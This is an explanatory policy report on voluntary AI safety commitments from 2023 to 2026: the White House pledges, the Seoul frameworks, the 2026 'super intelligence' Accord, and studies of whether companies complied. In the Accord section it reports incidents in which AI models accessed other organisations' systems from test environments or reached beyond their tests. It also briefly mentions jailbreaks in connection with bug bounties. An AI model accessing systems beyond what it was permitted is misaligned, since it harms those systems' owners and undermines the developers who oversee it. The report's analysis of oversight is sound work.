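# Voluntary commitments in frontier AI governance since 2023, and whether they lead to law

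## What is a voluntary commitment, and what else can a government use?

In AI governance, a voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its own conduct that no law required when the company made it. Much of the oversight of the most capable AI systems has relied on such promises since 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight of them to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to publish a report with every significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests they had run. The latest large set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

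In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called the companies' promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien left open whether the promises would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

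Codification means writing an existing voluntary practice into binding law, for example by requiring every developer to publish the model reports that the seven companies had promised. Displacement means that a promise delays, weakens or replaces a law that would otherwise have passed, as when legislators drop a bill on outside audits because the companies have already pledged to hire auditors. The two can happen together, because a law that codifies a weak promise may prevent a stronger law from passing.

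### The other terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in mid-2023. Each instrument sets its own threshold for which models it covers. The July 2023 promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which, read literally, excluded GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Without that change, a company that never led the field would have promised almost nothing about its own models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would instead cover only developers that train models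 with more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps computers perform in training, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Companies produce two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models and lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what the company will do if a model has them. For instance, a framework might bar the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons until the company has stronger safeguards. The evaluation nonprofit METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies that had published a framework, when twenty had promised one. A system card, which some companies call a model card, covers a single release and reports that model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4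 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House such reports.

Voluntary commitments are a form of soft law, which consists of standards, codes and pledges that guide conduct without legal penalties of their own. For example, in October 2026 the US standards agency NIST and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, which developers may follow or ignore (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Hard law is binding, and courts enforce it. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) places executive orders somewhere between the two, because a president can cancel them with a signature. That happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had placed mandatory requirements on developers. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, as Wang and colleagues note,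 so they outlasted the order, at least on paper.

Preemption is the rule by which US federal law overrides state law on the same matter. A bill can combine it with codification. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would write existing federal AI programs into statute and also allow the override of state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Much of the debate is about how far preemption should reach. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2026 Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than itself, which is usually called floor preemption.

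### Five instruments, ordered by force

Force here means what a government can do to a company that refuses or cheats, regardless of how strict the rules are. A statute may require so little that even a policy the company wrote itself is stricter, and some company policies may be stricter than any statute.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | The company | The company, and outsiders who read what it publishes | Criticism; the company may also rewrite the policy |
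| A promise to a government | Officials and companies together | Often nobody in particular | Embarrassment; in the US, possibly a case for deceiving the public |
| A testing agreement | A government agency and the company | The agency, which runs its own tests | The agency loses access and can complain |
| A compulsory information request | An agency or legislative committee with legal power to demand answers | The same body | A court can order an answer and punish a refusal |
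| A statute with penalties | A legislature | A regulator or attorney general | Fines or court orders |

The first two rows differ less than they appear to. Six companies published safety policies before the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government published a set of recommended processes alongside them, but the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that these were not policy that anyone must enact. A promise made directly to a government adds an audience and a date, and in the United States it may also add some legal exposure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that a company that broke its public commitments could face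 a case under that ban. But the same reasoning applies to a policy on the company's own website, and it works only if the promise is precise enough to break. One of the 2023 commitments was to "work toward" sharing information about risks, and it is hard to see how a prosecutor would prove that a company had failed to do that.

Wang and colleagues fault the 2023 commitments for having no mechanism to monitor them. The Accord partly fills that gap. Each signatory is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. But the company picks the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves".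 A company can also decline to sign. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

A testing agreement ranks higher because officials see the evidence for themselves instead of relying on the company's account. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, does the testing. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety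 Institute and renamed in 2025, examines frontier models for the government on a budget about eight times that of the US center.

Neither body can fine a company that withholds its model. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give UK AISI access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In the United States, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, companies may submit an unreleased frontier model for federal review up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities that August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not released the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework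 for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping to it.

A government can require a company to answer a request for information if it has the legal power to do so. It can also send requests that the company is free to decline, and the two kinds of letter can look identical. Congressional subpoenas are the compulsory requests most likely to matter soon. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee chairs promising investigations of AI companies. But even a subpoena compels only disclosure, so a company that truthfully describes a reckless practice has fully complied.

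Only a statute can both order a change in conduct and punish a company for not making it. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025. Governments can also influence companies through the software they buy, which fits none of the rows. Liu argues that companies that want federal contracts can be led to follow a standard that no law requires, and she thinks this is the most promising route for AI.

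### Why governments began with promises

The obvious reason to use voluntary commitments is speed, since they don't require a legislative vote. The seven companies took on their commitments "immediately" in July 2023, while the EU's AI Act, the main case of a government going straight to legislation, took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

Governments also did not know what to require. The White House text describes evaluating the safety of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and legislators can hardly mandate a test that nobody yet knows how to run. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* describes spending on regulators' technical expertise and makes a case for introducing binding requirements on the most capable models later.

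Congress was also divided in 2023, with Republicans holding the House and Democrats the Senate, which made legislation difficult, and AI bills stalled in the years that followed too. Liu gives the example of the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require a risk review before deployment. Its sponsor introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, but it has never had a floor vote. Liu also says the technology moves fast enough to make a bill outdated before it leaves committee. Wang and colleagues see some value in the flexibility of voluntary commitments, because companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal and can follow one approach across several countries.

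These reasons explain the use of voluntary commitments in 2023 better than in 2026. Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out mandatory licensing of AI development, so in that case the government chose a voluntary approach as a matter of policy, not because it lacked time. The shortage of expertise has also persisted through three years of commitments, at least in Washington. The Associated Press reports that the government's ability to check models has fallen further behind what the models can do.

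### Kept, effective, or copied

A company's promise raises three separate questions: whether the company kept it, whether it changed what the company did, and whether it shaped later law. People often confuse these questions, and a hypothetical case shows why they shouldn't.

Suppose a company called Larkfield has published a four-page test report with every model since 2021. In 2023 it promises its government that it will publish a test report with every model. Over the next three years it releases five models, each with a four-page report. The promise passes the first test because Larkfield kept it, but fails the second because Larkfield would have published the reports anyway. In 2026 the legislature passes an AI law about chatbots for children. The promise fails the third test because the drafters worked from toy-safety rules and never read Larkfield's reports.

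A broken voluntary commitment can also lead to law. If Larkfield had broken its promise spectacularly, angry legislators might have written the promise into law the following year.

Compliance, effect and influence on law also require different evidence. Judging compliance means comparing the promise with the record. Wang and colleagues did this for sixteen companies, using only what the companies themselves had published, so a company that kept a promise without publicizing it scores the same as one that ignored it. Judging effect requires an estimate of what the company would have done without the promise, which is much harder to get, and Wang and colleagues recommend progress reports partly for that reason. Influence on law shows up, if at all, in what later rule-makers copy, cite or build on. A practice they use in this way is a precedent in the ordinary sense, without the binding authority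 of a court decision. Politicians tend to claim a precedent early, when it can only be a forecast. When companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said on signing day that they set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety", as Mobile World Live reported.

### Chronology

- **July 2023:** Seven companies make eight voluntary commitments to the White House.
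- **November 2023:** At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate rejects a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **September 2025:** California enacts Senate Bill 53, on frontier developers.
- **June 2026:** Executive Order 14409 creates a voluntary federal review of unreleased frontier models.
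- **July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **August 2026:** The White House finalises its framework for testing models and does not publish it.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the Accord.
- **3 December 2026:** The signatories agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

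## What have AI companies promised governments since 2023?

AI companies have made most of their promises to governments in three texts: the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and the Accord of 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed all three. In 2023 the companies mainly promised to test their models and report the results. In Seoul they promised to decide in advance which risks would stop a release. The Accord is mostly about who checks a company's internal controls.

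### The eight White House commitments

The most detailed of the eight commitments is on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it can do. Company staff and outside experts are to red-team every major public release of a covered model. They must give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, what the model can do with tools or physical machinery, whether it can copy itself, and bias.

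The promises set no standard that a model must meet before release. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies never explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside testers would see the final version or an earlier one. A company could find that its new model gives real help to someone making a pathogen and release it anyway without clearly breaking any of the eight promises. The companies also did not say when they would let the public download and modify a model. Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were reluctant to.

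The report that a company must publish with each significant new model has to cover the safety tests, the model's effects on fairness, and any weakness that limits where people should use it. The company may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible, since some findings could help someone make a nerve agent, but the company alone decides what falls under it.

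Two commitments concern security. Companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers learned in training that a thief could use to run a copy. This includes limiting access to staff who need it for their jobs and having a program to detect insiders who might leak or steal the weights. Companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, for example by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs.

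The fifth commitment is to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, through a watermark or a record of where the file came from. Companies must also provide a tool that checks whether their own system made a given file. The commitment doesn't cover text or anything obviously artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. Ee and O'Brien noted that watermarking text is technically hard, but they couldn't tell whether that was why text was left out.

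The remaining promises are to work toward sharing information about risks, to prioritise research on harms to society, and to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI followed up on the first by launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders. The companies would presumably have kept building AI without the last promise.

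### Which models the promises cover

The scope clause limits the commitments on testing, model weights, bug bounties, watermarks and reports to models above a threshold, while those on information sharing, research and society's great challenges apply regardless of what a company builds.

In July 2023 the threshold was the "current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples. The word "current" is ambiguous. A model released in 2025 that beats everything from 2023 but trails the best model of its own year would be covered if "current" refers to the day of signing, but not if it refers to the day of release. Under the second reading, companies would be committed to publishing a safety report only for a model that beats every model already released.

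That September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) introduced a comparison with a company's own best model, which has the same ambiguity. If the comparison moves with time, the commitments don't cover a smaller, cheaper version of a company's flagship, even if far more people use it than the flagship. Neither version explains how to measure whether a model is "overall more powerful". A specialised model that was much better than GPT-4 at designing viruses but worse at everything else would probably fall outside the clause.

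The September signatories were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Some of these companies did not mainly train frontier models (Nvidia sells chips, for example), and their version of the text acknowledges that responsibilities depend on a company's role. It also has more qualifications. Companies are to conduct red-teaming and share information through the forum in ways consistent with privacy laws and "contractual obligations". They need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Because companies write their own contracts, a confidentiality agreement with a customer could become a reason not to share a finding.

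Apple joined the White House commitments on 26 July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies, as FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* reported. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) did not specify which version of the commitments Apple had accepted.

### When the White House promises lapse

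The promises are to last until regulation covers "substantially the same issues", but nobody specified whose regulation counts. California's Senate Bill 53 might count for a company based in California, or only a federal law might count. It is also unclear what happens if a law covers only some of the issues. A law on safety reports could end the promise about reports and leave the watermark promise in force, or a company could argue that the law had replaced all the promises.

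The change of president raised doubts about the commitments, although it is not among the conditions. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep their promises, and *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly committed to doing so. Inflection confirmed that its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected federal pressure on the companies to weaken.

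The lapse clause fits the official view in 2023 that law would follow. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises an "important bridge to government action" and mentioned a coming executive order and bipartisan legislation.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In Seoul, the companies addressed what to do with a model that turns out to be too dangerous, a question they had avoided in 2023. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of a model crossing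 one, and describe its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.

If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Suppose a company called Larkfield sets its threshold at a model that helps an untrained person make a nerve agent, and tests show that its new model can do this. Engineers add filters to block questions about nerve agents, but testers get around them within a day. If Larkfield has no better safeguard, it has promised not to release the model.

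But Larkfield sets its own threshold. If it had chosen "help that would let an untrained person kill a million people", the same model might have passed. The governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters contribute to the choice only "as appropriate". Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. So Larkfield could discover in March that its model crosses the threshold, raise the threshold in April with an explanation on its website, and release the model in May. This doesn't seem to break any of the commitments, although critics could compare the old framework with the new one.

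The Seoul commitments apply to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is slightly wider than the White House threshold of July 2023, because it includes models that only equal the most advanced one. But a company whose models are less capable might publish a framework that never applies to them. Under the Seoul text, companies are to assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, whereas the White House promise on red-teaming concerned public releases.

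A company must be open about all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as its home government, again "as appropriate". It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance, so it can meet this requirement by saying that they don't.

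The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed all eight White House promises, in the same order and nearly the same words. Within ten months, the American announcement had clearly served as a precedent for an international one, though both were voluntary. The Seoul text left out the White House clause saying that the promises would lapse when regulation arrived.

Sixteen companies signed at first. Ten were North American (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. The official list, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,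 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated the same day. Six of the sixteen companies in the White House scheme have never joined: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

Most large Chinese developers made their promises at home instead. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared them with the Seoul text and found similar promises on red-teaming and transparency, sometimes in identical language. The Chinese companies promised more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models, but did not promise to set risk thresholds. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have seen thresholds as too restrictive while it wanted to encourage AI. An industry alliance guided by China's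 industry ministry organised the commitments, so company promises are harder to distinguish from government policy than in the West. Singer also reports that recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A newer pledge, from 4 November 2026, covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Twenty organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba promised risk assessments, monitoring and a cut-off for agents that misbehave, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

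### The Accord of September 2026

The Accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with the president of OpenAI and Donald Trump. The "super intelligence" in its title is Trump's preferred name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt on the same day.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

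1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They cover hacking, biological threats and chemical threats, and they apply during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
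4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer includes a promise that was not in the earlier texts. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This followed a series of disclosures about such behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and incidents at Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their tests. Because these incidents happened during testing, a promise that takes effect at public release would not have covered them.

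The third layer, an independent audit, assesses only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose Larkfield's control against hacking is a weekly search of its logs. An auditor could confirm that the search happens every week and give Larkfield a clean report, even though a model could break into a hospital on Monday and go unnoticed until Friday. A good auditor would presumably object that weekly searches are too slow, but the Accord neither requires nor prevents this, and there is no shared standard to cite. The companies agreed to meet regularly and write standards, so one may exist later.

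The Accord also sets no threshold at which a company must hold back a model, which makes it weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had already signed. Its published wording does not define a frontier model. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish anything. No government agency has a role in checking compliance, and CNR's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), citing American media, noted that a breach carries no penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times, but he did not explain what it would do.

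The companies that signed the Accord did not promise to support any law, though they did raise the possibility of one. *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, from IANS, quotes them as saying, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They added that they were committed to the controls whether or not anyone required them. Supporters of regulation can cite the first statement as an admission that the steps are suitable for a statute, while opponents can use the second to argue that a law is unnecessary. The first statement is also weaker than the 2023 wording, in which the companies agreed to a text "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime" and said their promises would last until regulation arrived.

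### The deadlines set in December 2026

The Accord set no dates, but the White House announced a timetable after members of the administration's AI task force met all six companies on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls". The quotation is from a White House statement reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then and review compliance with the Accord (CNA, 2026).

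These deadlines make the Accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, an outsider can ask each company who its auditor is, and any company without one will have missed the deadline. The roadmap is also the first thing the companies have agreed to announce under the Accord, though it is a plan rather than a result.

The order of the steps is a little odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The plan for the technical controls has a deadline, but none has been announced for the controls themselves. An early auditor could help a company design better controls, but would then be assessing its own advice. Companies promised only to aim for a board committee meeting, so one whose committee first meets in March will not clearly have broken the promise. As of 4 December 2026, neither deadline had passed.

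### The three texts side by side

| | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | The Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | Seven companies in July 2023, eight in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, twenty since February 2025 | Six companies and the US president |
| **What triggers the duty** | For most promises, a new model more powerful than the industry's best (July text) or the company's own best (September text) | Developing or deploying a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones; the framework itself had a fixed deadline | Training and deploying frontier models, with no definition of "frontier" |
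| **What the company must publish** | A report with each significant new model in scope | A safety framework, changes to it with reasons, and information on how the company carries it out | Nothing under the Accord itself; a roadmap under the December timetable |
| **Who verifies** | Nobody | Nobody in particular; the company explains what part outsiders play, if any | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses, reporting to a committee of its board |
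| **When it lapses** | When regulation covers substantially the same issues | No end date | No end date; the companies remain committed whether or not a law requires the controls |

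## Have the companies kept their promises?

The companies have kept some of their promises, but for many others, nobody outside the company can tell. The evidence is best for the White House commitments, because researchers have scored all sixteen signatories against them. It is also fairly good for the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, since that promise had a deadline and anyone can look for the document. It is too early to judge the Accord, whose first deadline is 31 December 2026.

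### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Each of the sixteen companies received one point or zero on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

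A company earned a point if the researchers could find a document, published by the company itself by 31 December 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator describes. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers separately scored each pair of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or about 76%, and the whole team then discussed the other 117. Random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so 76% is not especially high. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

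OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff.

The average company had publicly documented just over half of what it promised, according to Wang and colleagues. Their paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results section, while the abstract on the conference website gives 52%. The company scores printed in the paper add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%, so the website's figure is about right.

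Companies did well on commitments they had other reasons to keep. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which they also do to sell the models. All sixteen also got a point for joining a forum on safety practices, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

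The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. That is eight of a possible 48 points, with sixteen companies each scored on three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other eleven earned none.

The paper's results section gives 22.9% for the same commitment, which would be eleven points. That conflicts with the same section's report that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, because the other five could then have at most ten points in total. The extra three points seem to be Palantir's, since one version of the scores gives it all three while the text lists it among the companies with none.

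The highest score, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images. That score is inflated because half of the companies got all four points for not making models that produce sound or images. Leaving those 32 points out of both the points earned and the points available lowers the overall average from 52.5% to about 49%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had at least fifteen months to publish something, so extra time probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores are for things the companies would have done anyway.

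### What a zero means

Under this scoring, a company gets zero on an indicator if it has published nothing about it. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. On the other 23, a company could do exactly what it had promised and still score zero.

Suppose a company called Larkfield stores its model weights on machines with no internet connection, gives only six employees access, and has a team monitoring those six. It publishes none of this because a description of its defences would help a thief, so it scores zero out of three. A competitor that lets hundreds of employees copy its weights but describes its access controls on a web page might score one.

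Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could make the weights easier to steal. But they argue that companies could probably disclose more than they do, because each of the three indicators had been met publicly by at least one company. This seems right for a statement like "we have an insider threat program", which would help a thief very little. We still don't know how many of the eleven companies with no points had neglected security and how many just hadn't disclosed what they do.

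Some of the zeros also went to signatories that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. The 17% therefore reflects a mix of broken promises, undisclosed compliance and promises that hardly applied, and no one can separate these using the public record.

The scoring could also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for meeting a minimum standard, even when a company's other actions worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

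A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how well a company kept a commitment. For example, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review published a year after the first commitments, reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounty programs that technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said the commitment was worded so loosely that a program could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply.

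Stein-Perlman accused OpenAI of failing to meet even this low standard, because its bounty program excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence is from five months later, gave OpenAI full credit for bounties. OpenAI might have widened its program in between, or the two assessments might have used different criteria.

Transformer also reports that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the red-teaming commitment mentions. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. That test is reasonable, but Meta had promised to give significant attention to self-copying itself. OpenAI staff rushed through the internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, according to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites, but a company earns the same point for red-teaming however long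 its tests last.

### Sending the companies test reports

In February 2024 an independent researcher tested the companies more directly, by looking up how each one receives reports of flaws and then sending in test reports to see whether the process worked. The researcher scored the fifteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by then, and gave Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, a separate score. The exercise covered both ordinary security holes and problems with the models themselves, such as jailbreaks and bias.

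Google and Nvidia scored 20 out of 20, and Microsoft and Google DeepMind scored 18. Anthropic scored 13 and OpenAI 12. The lowest scores were 5 each for IBM and Palantir, 4 for Scale AI and 1 for Stability AI. The average was about 11.

These are poor results for such an easy test. A company would have scored 17, enough for fifth place, by listing an email address and answering the messages sent to it. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies knew how to publish an address. The companies handled ordinary security holes better than problems with models, perhaps because software companies have dealt with security holes for decades.

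The ranking differs a lot from the one based on documents. Nvidia had a perfect score for dealing with reports, but no points on the two White House indicators about bounties, which measure whether a company rewards people for reporting flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI had full marks for bounties and mediocre marks for dealing with reports. Nvidia's zero is fair under the wording of the White House commitments, which include rewards. But someone who has just found a way to get bomb-making instructions out of a model mainly needs a person at the company to read the message. The practices the British government recommended in 2023 included a clear public process for reports about models.

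The test covers a small part of what the companies promised, and it is almost three years old. But it measured what companies did when somebody wrote to them, which their documents cannot show.

### How many Seoul signatories published a safety framework?

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of who has done so, had eleven of the twenty signatories in an early version from around that time:

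- **Finished framework (10):** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI.
- **Draft (1):** xAI.
- **Something else (2):** IBM summarized its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- **Nothing (7):** 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

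Four of the twenty had joined only days before the deadline, so it is fairer to look at the original sixteen, who had almost nine months. Nine of them had a finished framework, one had a draft, two had published something else and four had published nothing.

Nvidia appears in a later version of the list, and xAI has since replaced its draft. METR's last full count, in December 2025, was twelve of twenty companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, more than a year after the deadline. These are clear breaches, because the companies promised to publish a document by a set date.

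It is harder to say whether the published frameworks contain what the companies promised. Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original sixteen had failed to meet every component of the promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. This presumably means each company missed at least one component rather than all of them, because Meta had published a framework by then.

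In Seoul the companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and "not to develop or deploy" a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that nine included capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. Nine included conditions for stopping a release, and eight included conditions for stopping development. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had all three.

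A company could argue that the word "or" lets it choose between stopping development and stopping release. On this reading Amazon, Magic and xAI also pass, so between six and nine of the twenty signatories had a framework that contained the central parts of the promise. Cohere's framework had none of the three elements, and its list of risks includes malware and illegal discrimination but not biological weapons.

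METR records whether a framework contains a certain kind of provision, not whether the provision would constrain the company in practice. It counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute concluded that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because it had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Both could be right if xAI's framework mentions holding back a model but doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

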